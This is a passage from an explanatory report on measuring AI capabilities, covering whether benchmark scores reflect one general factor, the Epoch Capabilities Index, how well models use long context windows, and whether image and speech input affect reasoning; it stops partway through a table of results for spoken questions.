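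Training data is another possible cause. Companies train their models on much of the same text from the internet, and a model that has learned more of it will know more chemistry and more history, even without any general ability. Tests also overlap in what they require, as Dhar and colleagues suggested. Almost all involve reading instructions, keeping track of several steps and giving the answer in the right form. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that overlaps like these could produce a general factor in people even if no single ability existed.

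Developers also target the same benchmarks, the ones customers and journalists look at. A company with a large budget can pay for training problems in mathematics, coding and office work at the same time, and its scores would rise on all three even if the skills had nothing in common inside the model. Training on material close to the tests may also inflate the scores.

### Separating size from ability

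Larger models usually do better on most tests, so a general factor might be little more than a measure of size. Kearns examined this with 4,395 models from the leaderboard that Ilić and Gignac used and 19 tasks from BIG‑Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles mostly about language and logic. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters, then measured how far each model's score was from the prediction. If models of a certain size typically score 60 on one task and 40 on another, size cannot explain why one of them scores 66 and 45.

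After controlling for model size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest component's share of the variation fell from about 62 percent to 49 percent. Size therefore explains part of the tendency for scores to rise together, but most of it remains among models of the same size.

Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is illusory. A standard factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the variation that the tasks share. Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", in which a language model's size influences several abilities and each ability influences scores along an S-shaped curve. In this analysis, the dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent.

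The S-shaped curve relating scores to ability broke up the dominant factor, not the adjustment for size. Kearns also ran a version with the curve but no information about size, and it gave almost the same split of 41, 37 and 14 percent. The version with size describes the data more simply. It also had lower errors than a rival method on 12 of 19 tasks held back for prediction, though the average improvement was not statistically significant.

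The three factors may also reflect levels of difficulty more than kinds of ability. One covers simple tasks, such as counting objects and reading a small table, which fairly small models can do. Another covers logical deduction and spotting sarcasm, and improves at larger sizes. The third covers tracking a sequence of many changes, such as people swapping objects, which mostly only the largest models can do. All three rise with model size, and the method allows them to correlate, so a general ability could still underlie them, as in the usual account of human intelligence.

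None of this can be repeated directly on frontier models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models. Even if they did, size would be a poorer guide to accuracy, since o1 showed that accuracy also depends on reinforcement learning and on how long a model works on a question.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, assumes from the start that one number can describe a model. It is based on item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Half marks on a hard paper may be a better result than 80 percent on an easy one, so the method estimates the students' ability and the papers' difficulty together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

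expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the expected score is 50 percent. The slope, α, sets how quickly the score changes as C moves away from D. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can answer one of them needs only a small gain in capability to answer nearly all of them.

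Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of ARC‑AGI at 145.4 and its slope at 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so it should score about 72 percent, since 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)) is 0.72. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same model should score about 59 percent on it.

| Model's ECI | WeirdML | ARC‑AGI |
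|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | over 99% |

Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, would leave the formula's predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT‑5. In November 2026 it gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 and reported that GPT‑6.2 Astra was roughly level. Both models are about 24 points above GPT‑5, or 1.2 times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT‑5. The scale has no natural zero, so it would be meaningless to call them 16 percent more capable than GPT‑5.

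Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests and reports scores for 264 models. A test counts for more if its slope is steep and its results are consistent, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues assigned weights to their ten domains themselves, as Artificial Analysis does for its index. The list is heavy on mathematics and coding, with a few image tests and, as in the Artificial Analysis index, apparently none with sound.

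The method came from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had scores for 1,324 model-benchmark pairs, about a fifth of those possible, and the formula in effect estimated the rest. They used one number per model for simplicity, and wrote that "of course" it cannot fully capture a model's capabilities.

The evidence for a general ability is how well the index predicts models' performance, since it would give every model a single score even if models had two unrelated abilities. Ho and colleagues' version accounted for an average of 71 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. It also tracked METR's time horizons more closely than a typical single benchmark did. Epoch AI cautions that the index inherits the weaknesses of its benchmarks,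 and that developers can optimize a model for particular tests without making it generally better.

### What one number leaves out

The prediction errors follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE‑bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI reported a matching pattern in 2025. The second component in Burnham's analysis, after general capability, separated out models that were strong at coding and weaker at vision and mathematics.

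The mathematical part is visible in the scores Epoch AI published in 2025. OpenAI's o3‑mini, at its medium setting, and Claude Opus 4.1, without extended reasoning, had nearly the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), about 138.6. On a set of competition mathematics problems, o3‑mini got 64 percent and Claude got 40 percent. Claude presumably made up the difference on other tests. Their similar ECI scores would have badly misled a customer who wanted a mathematics tutor.

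### Reasoning, breadth or general improvement

The general factor is not the same as core reasoning. Tests of recalled knowledge and instruction following also load highly on it, and a separate sign of reasoning remains after the factor is removed. When Krakauer removed the first component from five tests, the two that require the most reasoning, competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond, still correlated at 0.59.

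Krakauer also found that most of the other leftover correlations were negative, and took this as evidence that models gain one skill at the expense of another. That inference is unsafe because all five tests contribute about equally to the first component. Removing that component leaves each model with scores that must add up to roughly zero, so the average correlation between the leftovers has to be about −0.25 whatever the models are like. Krakauer's was −0.24.

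The factor covers abilities that models can show in text, along with some tool use, so it does not measure feature breadth either. The little evidence on images suggests that skill with them follows the general trend less closely, and hearing is hardly represented.

General improvement fits the evidence best. Release date alone accounts for 47 to 72 percent of the variation on each of Krakauer's five tests. A strong factor remains after adjusting for date, and in Kearns's data after adjusting for size, so some models are also better all round than others of the same age or size. More computation, better data and better training would each improve a model all round.

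Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects ability or achievement (skill acquired through training). Chollet's distinction between skill and efficient learning raises the same question, which no analysis of correlations between scores could answer.

The dispute between reasoning and breadth matters little in practice when models differ widely in overall quality, at least for work in text. It matters much more for models released within a few months of each other, because their overall quality is similar and their particular strengths make up more of the difference. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT‑6.2 Astra are level on the index, so anyone choosing between them has to decide which abilities count.

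## Longer context windows and reasoning

Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released in April 2025, has an advertised context window of ten million tokens, or about 15,000 pages according to AI Central's *The million token models*. In Epoch AI's data from that year, it maintained 80 percent accuracy only on inputs of up to about 460 tokens, roughly a page. OpenAI's o3, released the same month with a window of 200,000 tokens, maintained that accuracy on inputs of up to about 126,000 tokens.

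These shorter figures are effective context lengths, which vary with the task and the accuracy required. Neither the effective nor the advertised length measures how well a model reasons about what it has found. A larger window guarantees that both conflicting clauses in the 500-page contract fit, but not that the model will recognize the conflict.

### Why models use less than they can hold

A language model draws on earlier text through attention. For each new token, it scores the earlier tokens for relevance and divides a fixed total of attention among them. Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind, whose explanation appears in The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results*, therefore recommends trimming irrelevant material. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the share of attention that goes to the needed passage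 as:

share = eˢ ÷ (eˢ + the sum of eᵗ over all other tokens)

Here *s* is the score of the passage the model needs, treated as a single token, and *t* is the score of each other token. Suppose eˢ is 1,000 and each unrelated token contributes 0.01. The passage gets 99 percent of the attention among 1,000 unrelated tokens and 50 percent among 100,000. A near-copy of the passage that contributes 800, such as another clause about notice periods, takes as much attention as 80,000 unrelated tokens.

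Real models repeat this calculation many times in parallel, and a smaller share does not always produce a wrong answer. One of the models Liu tested got only slightly worse until the share fell to about 35 percent, then declined quickly.

Passages that resembled the answer also lowered accuracy in Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models. Chroma asked the models for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and added sentences to the input about a professor's best advice or the classmate's worst. One such sentence lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew with the length of the input. Claude models tended to reply that they could not find the answer, while GPT models more often gave a wrong answer confidently.

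Training also includes fewer long inputs, because few texts run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of one model trained on inputs of different lengths. Accuracy dropped abruptly on inputs longer than any in training. Training on longer inputs helped overall, but at 256,000 tokens the version trained on inputs of up to a million tokens did worse than the one trained on up to 512,000, probably because it had not been trained for long enough.

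### From finding a sentence to comparing reports

In the simplest long-context test, needle-in-a-haystack, a model answers a question about one sentence hidden in a long text. The question usually shares words with the sentence, so the model can succeed by matching them. Chroma describes a harder variant, NoLiMa, where the question might be which character has been to Helsinki when the text mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Neither version requires the model to combine passages from different parts of the text.

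Hsieh and colleagues built RULER, a benchmark with 13 tasks. Some hide several needles, and others ask the model to follow a chain of variables (X2 = X1, X3 = X2), find the most frequent words, or answer questions when the answers are surrounded by irrelevant paragraphs. They defined a model's effective length as the longest input on which it averaged more than 85.6 percent, the score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, on 4,000 tokens. The table shows five of the 17 models they tested in 2024.

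| Model | Advertised window | Effective length | Score at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | over 128,000 | 94.4% |
| GPT‑4 | 128,000 | 64,000 | 81.2% |
| GLM4 (9B) | 1 million | 64,000 | 83.1% |
| Qwen2 (72B) | 128,000 | 32,000 | 53.7% |
| LWM (7B) | 1 million | under 4,000 | 65.0% |

These effective lengths depend heavily on the threshold. With a pass mark of 80 percent instead of 85.6, GPT‑4 would have passed at its full 128,000 tokens. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether their artificial tasks predict performance on real documents.

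MRCR requires a model to tell near-identical items apart. The eight-needle version hides eight requests of the same form in a long conversation, each with its own answer. If the requests were all for a poem about rain, the model might have to reproduce the fifth poem. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of published results from March, gives these scores for GPT‑5.4:

| Input length (tokens) | GPT‑5.4 |
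|---|---|
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 97.3% |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 86.0% |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 79.3% |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 57.5% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |

By July, OpenAI reported about 74 percent in the longest range for both GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.6 Sol, so the score had doubled within a few months. Comparisons between companies are less reliable, because published results for GPT‑5.2 alone range from 63.9 to 77 percent at around 256,000 tokens, depending on the settings and on how testers average the scores. The test also does not measure most of what people mean by reasoning, because the answer is already in the text and the model only has to count and copy.

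A lawyer reviewing a contract also has to notice what is missing from it. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests this skill by giving models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, then asking them to list the omissions. The inputs averaged only 5,000 tokens. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71.2 percent on a measure that penalizes both missed omissions and false reports, and GPT‑4o scored 42 percent. On changes to computer code, no model scored above 40 percent.

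When Fu and colleagues inserted unrelated lines instead, all three models they tested found almost all of those in the poems. The researchers suspect that attention handles omissions badly because a gap contains no token to attend to. Scores rose by 35.7 percent on average when a placeholder marked each gap. This fits their explanation, but a placeholder also shows the model where to look. AbsenceBench is easier than the lawyer's job in one respect, because the model has the complete original to compare with, whereas the lawyer has to know what a contract should contain.

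LongBench v2 is closer to ordinary work. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it as 503 multiple-choice tasks on documents, conversations, code and structured data, with inputs of 8,000 to two million words. *Long Context Benchmarks* lists scores of 63.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.7 percent for people and 46 percent for GPT‑4o. Multiple choice makes grading simple, but it lets a model guess, or rule out wrong options without finding the evidence.

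In August 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced AA‑LCR, a benchmark of 100 questions on sets of documents averaging about 100,000 tokens. Models answer in their own words. The answers do not appear directly in the documents, so the model has to infer them from several places, for example by comparing financial figures across company reports. Individual human testers got 40 to 60 percent right on their first attempt, but every question was answered correctly by at least one tester.

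The launch summary for Artificial Analysis' long-context reasoning benchmark, *AA-LCR*, put recent frontier models at 20 to 60 percent, but the detailed results ranged from 14 percent to 69.3 percent, with o3 scoring highest. By late 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 led *AA-LCR v1.1* with 88.7 percent. Some of the rise could come from the change of version. With 100 questions, a score near 88 percent has a margin of error of about six points, so the rise is too large to be chance, but chance could explain Kimi K3's lead of 0.4 points over the next model.

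Of the six tests, AA‑LCR gives the best evidence that models can reason over long text, although Artificial Analysis had already dropped it from its main index by then. Its coverage is narrow. The original version had 63 questions about company documents and only six about legal ones, and its inputs would fill about a tenth of a million-token window.

### How small errors add up

Questions that draw on many facts magnify small differences in retrieval. Suppose a model finds each needed fact with probability 0.98, the errors are independent, and one missing fact spoils the answer:

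- With 8 facts, the model finds them all with probability 0.98⁸, or about 85 percent.
- With 40 facts, the probability is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 percent.

To reach 85 percent on the 40-fact question, the model would need to find each fact 99.6 percent of the time. That 1.6-point improvement would barely change the score on a needle test, but it would nearly double the score on the 40-fact question with no change in how the model reasons. A rising score on a test like AA‑LCR could therefore come from more reliable retrieval, better reasoning or both. In practice, errors are often not independent, since a model that overlooks one table in a report will miss every figure in it.

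### The growth of usable length

In 2025, Epoch AI found that usable context length was growing much faster than advertised context windows. On two long-context benchmarks, the input length at which the top models reached 80 percent accuracy had grown more than 250-fold in nine months. Advertised windows would have grown about 13-fold in that time, at Epoch AI's estimated rate of 30-fold a year.

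The exact multiple is uncertain. The best single result grew about 128-fold, from Gemini 1.5 Pro's 6,855 tokens in September 2024 to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 876,930 in June 2025. Individual estimates are also very noisy. Epoch AI's table lists the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro twice, at about 122,500 tokens and about 13,600. But even growth several times slower than Epoch AI's estimate would have outpaced the growth of advertised windows.

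The growth trend in advertised windows has since ended. Thirtyfold growth from Llama 4 Scout's ten million tokens would have produced a window of about 300 million by April 2026. Instead, AI Central counted five frontier models that reached one million in early 2026, a size Google had announced two years before. Judged by their advertised window, Google's models barely progressed in that time, but they became much better at using the window. Gemini's score on MRCR at up to 128,000 tokens rose from 58 percent in June 2025 to 84.9 percent in February 2026.

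### Whether length itself does harm

A longer input can make a model less accurate even when it can still retrieve the relevant passages. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by splitting short problems into the evidence and the question, and inserting up to 30,000 tokens of essays between them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, could still recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems word for word, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2 percent.

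Accuracy also fell when Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces. In their example, a problem states that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model repeated all three statements but then described the value of x2 as unknown. Accuracy still dropped when they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. Larger commercial models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces, GPT‑4o dropped seven points on school mathematics and one on general knowledge.

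One weakness of the experiment is that Du and colleagues tested recitation separately from problem-solving. A model that can recite the evidence when asked may still overlook it while solving a problem, so "perfect retrieval" here means only that the model was able to find the evidence.

Liu's retest, from November 2026, further weakens the case that longer input itself lowers accuracy. Liu tested five open models with at most three billion parameters, hiding a statement such as a code for "the river" among random words, random numbers or a repeated sentence. This filler barely lowered the accuracy of four of the models, and one of them still answered at least 96 percent correctly at 32,000 tokens. Masking the same filler lowered that model's score by 46 points. Masking probably lowers accuracy by itself, because it leaves long gaps in the numbering of positions, which models do not encounter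 in training. At about 4,000 tokens, blank spaces also lowered a model's score on general-knowledge questions from 59.1 to 36 percent, while ordinary filler lowered it to 57.5 percent.

Liu concludes that competition between passages causes most retrieval failures. In the main experiment, filler in the same format as the needed statement cut accuracy to between 11 and 21 percent, but the drop came almost entirely from statements that gave a different code for the same river. A careful human reader would also have to guess if a text gave two codes for the river and no way to choose between them. Chroma's distractors are better evidence of harmful competition, because a reader can tell a professor from a classmate. Liu allows that length may still hurt reasoning, and the essay results in Du and colleagues' study are a reason to think it does, at least for small models.

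For someone with a long contract, it matters less whether length or content causes the errors, since a longer document usually contains more similar clauses. In a test very close to comparing a single page with the whole contract, Chroma asked models 306 questions about past conversations, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did significantly better with the short version. Letting the models reason first improved both scores but didn't close the gap. Chroma sells software for retrieving relevant passages, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it published the code so others can repeat the test.

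Tests in 2026 found the same pattern in newer models. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss was 10.4 points, though one model showed no decline. Most models also invented more answers about things the documents did not mention. *General Decision Models* (October 2026) reports that DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro and GLM‑5.3 became less accurate beyond 16,000 tokens on one benchmark. On another, both were least accurate when the evidence was near the middle of the input. Chroma had found no notable effect of position on its needle test, so the weakness in the middle probably depends on the task.

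None of these retests covers GPT‑6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Given the gains on MRCR and AA‑LCR, the decline probably now begins at much longer contexts in the best models, but there is little reason to assume it has disappeared.

### The window as working space

A chain of thought shares the context window with the input. On AA‑LCR, o3 wrote 2.7 million tokens in total, or about 27,000 per question if Artificial Analysis ran each question once. Together with 100,000 tokens of documents, that would fill almost all of a 128,000-token window. A model with a smaller window would have to read less or reason less, so here the added feature, a longer window, directly supports reasoning.

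Reasoning also helps a model use its context window. Epoch AI's table gives Claude Opus 4 an effective length of about 2,500 tokens in one entry and 10,600 in another, which apparently allowed 8,000 tokens for reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures are 2,600 and 13,500. The advertised window was 200,000 tokens in all four entries. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* reports that reasoning before answering substantially improved results on LongBench v2.

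Part of the benefit may come from copying the evidence out of the long input. Du and colleagues had a small model, Mistral 7B, first recite the relevant passages and then solve the problem from the recitation alone. With 26,000 tokens of essays in the input, its score on school mathematics rose from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. The method depends on the model finding the right passages.

Extra reasoning does not always improve results enough to justify the added tokens. On AbsenceBench it raised scores by only 7.9 percent while adding about 8,000 tokens, nearly three times the length of the average document. When AA‑LCR launched, GPT‑4.1, which had a million-token window but no extended reasoning, scored higher on it than the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The ability to use long text is therefore partly separate from the ability to reason at length, even if each supports the other.

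Newer models can also work out more without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measured tasks by how long they take people, as METR does, but made the model answer without a chain of thought. Its estimate for GPT‑6 Astra was in line with the UK AI Security Institute's figure of 30 minutes for mathematics. An earlier forecast was that models would pass seven minutes by 2028. On METR's tasks, where the model can write and use tools, its time horizon was about a work week. The two sets of tasks differ, but the gap is so large that most of what GPT‑6 Astra can work out probably still depends on being able to write.

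### Context in place of further training

A model can learn from examples in its context window without any change to its parameters, as it does with the sample grids in an ARC puzzle. But it loses what it learned this way when the window is cleared, which is one reason GPT‑5 scored zero on long-term memory storage in the ten-domain test. Epoch AI argues in an essay on very long contexts that a large enough window could substitute for learning after training, because a model could keep its whole working history in the window.

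The essay estimates how much history that would be. If an agent records its screen twice a second and each image takes 250 tokens, it uses 500 tokens a second:

| Window | Computer use it can hold |
|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | about half an hour |
| 10 million tokens | about six hours |
| 10 billion tokens | about eight months |

Text takes up much less room. Epoch AI assumes that an office worker reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks another 60,000 or so, and rounds the total to 100,000. A year's work would then be about 35 million tokens, only a few times the size of Llama 4 Scout's advertised window.

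Much of what people learn at work is hard to write down, and Epoch AI accepts that a text record would lose some of it. It suggests that a model could use idle time to reorganize its notes, or store experience in a denser numerical form than text. A more immediate problem is that models can become unreliable well before their context windows are full, as when models running a simulated vending-machine business sometimes lost large sums. In long chats, models can also fixate on their earlier mistakes, so a longer record may preserve bad habits along with useful lessons.

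Chollet's formula is a reason to be careful about calling this better reasoning. It counts experience in the denominator, so a model that needs eight months of recordings to learn a job is less intelligent, by that measure, than one that learns it equally well from a week of them. A longer window lets a model draw on more experience but does not by itself make the model learn more from each hour. On the breadth and use views, a model that could learn a job after training would be a major advance, however much experience it needed.

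Long windows may also improve reasoning indirectly, by allowing longer attempts during reinforcement learning. A model could work on a research problem for the equivalent of weeks before receiving a reward. Epoch AI points out that attempts that long would slow research, because developers would wait weeks to find out whether a new training method worked.

Cost is another obstacle. In the standard form of attention, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so an input 10,000 times as long requires about 100 million times as many comparisons. Google DeepMind built a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of ten million tokens but did not release it because it was too expensive to run. According to Willison, in March 2026 Google still charged higher rates for prompts above 200,000 tokens and OpenAI for prompts above 272,000, while Anthropic had dropped its surcharge for windows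 of up to a million. Many harnesses avoid the expense by condensing the history.

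## Image and audio input and reasoning

Suppose the 500-page contract is a scan instead of a text file. The words are the same, so a model that can read scans has only gained a new way to receive a problem it could already attempt. But if a floor plan in the appendix marks the rooms the tenant may sublet, the model has to work with shapes and positions, which the text alone never required. Image input could then add an ability, if the model can reason about what the plan shows.

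### Two ways to add a modality

One design attaches an image or audio encoder to a finished language model through a small connecting network. The language model still does the reasoning, so adding image input should neither improve nor harm its reasoning. *SeeingEye* (2025) separates perception from reasoning entirely. One model examines the picture and passes a structured description to an unmodified text-only model, which works out the answer but cannot use any visual detail the description omits.

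The other design trains one network on a mixture of text, images and sound from the start. There is some reason to expect this to improve reasoning as well as add new kinds of input, because what the network learns about shape and movement from pictures might help it with a written geometry problem. Reasoning could also get worse if images take up training that would otherwise have gone to text.

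With either design, a problem should ideally be no harder as a picture than as text. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) turned the mathematics problems in the MATH‑500 benchmark into images, and every model it tested did worse on them. The paper divides the loss into misreading and what it calls the reasoning-access gap. If a model scores 90 percent on the original text, 88 percent on text extracted from the images and 80 percent on the images themselves, misreading accounts for 2 points and the reasoning-access gap for the other 8. The paper suggests that the gap may arise in the separate-encoder design because training teaches the model what an image means without making the image trigger the reasoning that the same words would.

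Some models lose much more accuracy than others when problems are given as images instead of text. On 5,000 mathematics problems in *VisTIRA* (2026), GPT‑5 scored 79.9 percent with text and 73.9 percent with images. Qwen3‑VL‑4B, a small open model, lost only about one point on a subset of 814 problems, a difference that could be due to chance.

*TokenSwap* (2026) replaced individual words in a question with pictures of the things they named. One picture lowered accuracy by 13.5 points and several lowered it by about 20, though models with extended reasoning lost less. Lengthening the input by itself changed accuracy by at most one point. Some of the loss may come from ambiguity, since a photograph of a Labrador could stand for "Labrador", "dog" or "pet".

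### Asking the questions without the pictures

A high score on a visual benchmark doesn't always require vision. The basic control is to give a model the same questions without their images. If the images are essential, the score should fall to roughly chance.

On early versions of MMMU, GPT‑4V, the version of GPT‑4 with image input, scored far above random guessing even without the images. MMMU has 11,500 questions with images from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, most of them with four answer options. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) put random guessing at 22.1 percent. GPT‑4V scored 53.6 percent with the images and 45.1 percent without them.

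*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng et al., 2024) gives an example of how this happens. One question shows a political cartoon and asks which group most strongly supported the Grange, represented by a figure in the cartoon. Llama 3, a text-only model, recognized the Grange as a farmers' organization and chose "Western farmers".

Both papers produced stricter tests. For MMStar, which came from the first, eight language models attempted questions from existing benchmarks without images. The researchers dropped any question that more than two models got right, and then selected 1,500 by hand. Yue and colleagues built MMMU‑Pro in three steps:

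1. Four open language models attempted each MMMU question ten times without images. The team dropped every question that at least three of the models got right more than half the time.
2. From the remainder, the team drew 60 questions per subject and raised the number of options from four to ten. Experts removed 70 questions with no clear connection to their images, leaving 1,730.
3. Annotators photographed or captured each question on a screen, to make a second version with all the text inside the image.

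GPT‑4o's score fell at every step, from 69.1 percent on MMMU to 64.7 after the filtering, 54.0 with ten options and 49.7 on the screen images. The extra options lowered the score by nearly 11 points. The drop would have been about 6 points if GPT‑4o had picked at random whenever it couldn't work out the answer, so it had probably also been ruling out weak options.

### Subtracting the text-only score

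The problem returned with stronger models. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models on six image and video benchmarks and found that they kept, on average, 70 to 80 percent of their scores without any images. The models often described images they had not been given. The table shows the score with images minus the score without them, using the 2024 results for MMMU and the *Mirage* results for MMMU‑Pro.

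| Model | Test | With images | Without images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphinx‑X‑MoE | MMMU | 44.8% | 43.6% | 1.2 |
| GPT‑4V | MMMU | 53.6% | 45.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MMMU‑Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 18.4 |
| GPT‑5.1 | MMMU‑Pro | 76.0% | 47.9% | 28.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MMMU‑Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 36.4 |

With images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the gap between scores with and without images nearly doubled. The wider gap may reflect better vision, and also a greater tendency to point out that the image is missing, since a refusal earns no points.

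The difference also doesn't measure the share of questions on which GPT‑5.1 used the image. It got 829 of the 1,730 questions right without images and about 1,315 with them. If it got those 829 right again, it solved about 486 of the other 901, or 54 percent. Asadi and colleagues also scored it on the 428 questions that none of three models could answer without images, and it got 67 percent of those right. This figure is probably higher because some of the 829 were lucky guesses that GPT‑5.1 did not repeat when it had the image. In that case, subtracting one score from the other would understate what the images contributed.

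Removing every question that some model got right without the image introduces its own bias, because it leaves questions with surprising answers, on which a sensible guess is usually wrong. On a microscopy test with five options per question, GPT‑5.1's score fell from 61.5 to 15.4 percent after this cleaning, below the 20 percent expected from random guessing.

The prompt's wording also affects scores in the no-image control. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT‑5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse in most subjects than when they didn't mention the missing image. *Mirage* attributes the better results to hidden patterns in the benchmarks. A developer who screens questions by asking for guesses will therefore miss some that a model can answer without the image.

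Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how much such patterns help by training a text-only model on part of a benchmark's questions and answers and testing it on the rest. VSI‑Bench tests spatial understanding with templated questions, and the answer to more than half of its counting questions is "2". Training raised the model's score on this benchmark by 17.9 points. On MMMU, training added almost nothing, although GPT‑4o answered 52.3 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that models answer MMMU questions mainly using knowledge from earlier training.

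Better knowledge can raise a model's visual score even if its vision has not improved. Brown and colleagues found that, in one family of open models, using a larger language model raised the MMMU score more than turning on image input did. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol reached 88.8 percent on MMMU. That matches the best human experts in Yue and colleagues' comparison, but without a text-only score, we can't tell how much the score depends on the images.

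Some questions do require the image. *Seeing Is Solving* tested six models on 376 school mathematics problems whose figures contain information missing from the text. Without the figures, the models overwhelmingly declined to answer and were rarely right.

### Easy reasoning, hard perception

ClockBench tests whether models can tell the time from a clock face. Most people can do this, and it takes little reasoning, but a model has to judge the angles of thin hands. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that at the benchmark's launch in September 2025, the best model read 13.3 percent of 180 clocks correctly, compared with 89.1 percent for people. The median error was an hour for the best model and three minutes for people.

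Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the best model at 50.1 percent and people at 90.1 percent. By September 2026, GPT‑5.6 Sol had reached 66.7 percent, against 90.7 percent for people. Illingworth suggests that models improved because anyone can generate unlimited labelled pictures of clocks. That is plausible. ClockBench keeps its test clocks private, but that would not stop developers from training models on generated pictures.

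Reasoning could in principle correct some of the errors. At 4:40 the hour hand is 140 degrees clockwise from twelve and the minute hand is at 240 degrees. A model that confuses the two would read 8:23. But at 8:23 the hour hand should be at about 252 degrees, and the hand the model took for the hour hand is at 240. A model that checked would notice the mismatch if it could measure the angle to within about 12 degrees.

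Early results suggest that models did not manage this. On an older leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the plain version of Qwen 3‑VL scored 39.4 percent, while the version trained to reason at length scored 14.4 percent. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* called it an open question whether scaling up existing methods would improve such skills. ClockBench's hypothesis is that the task requires reasoning about the picture itself. A chain of thought is text, so if a model begins by wrongly writing that the hour hand is near the eight, the later steps build on the mistake.

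Extended reasoning has mixed effects on other perception tests. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) showed models eye-test charts and asked which way each symbol faced.

| Model | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% |
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% |

Thinking mode raised Grok's accuracy by 32 points and slightly lowered GPT's. Reducing the prompt had an even larger effect on Claude, whose score through the API fell from 98.6 to 50.1 percent. A low score on a perception test may therefore reflect the wording of the prompt as much as the model's vision.

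The newest models still make mistakes on harder images, even with tools. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives models 161 questions about scientific images, along with tools for running code and inspecting the picture, and counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in all three attempts. Gemini 4 Carbon led in November with 64 percent, and GPT‑6 Astra had 63. On a question about the position of a faint protein spot, GPT‑6 Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly, while Grok 4.7 viewed the image 20 times and still answered incorrectly because it measured the printed label instead of the spot.

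### The same questions in speech

*Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for audio. Its benchmark, VERA, has 2,931 questions from five text benchmarks, which cover competition mathematics, web research, graduate science, long conversations and factual recall. Language models rewrote the questions to be spoken, for example by spelling out symbols, and a speech program read them aloud. The table shows four of the systems tested.

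| System | Form | Mathematics | Average of five subjects | Seconds to first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑realtime | Speech | 6.1% | 11.3% | 2.7 |
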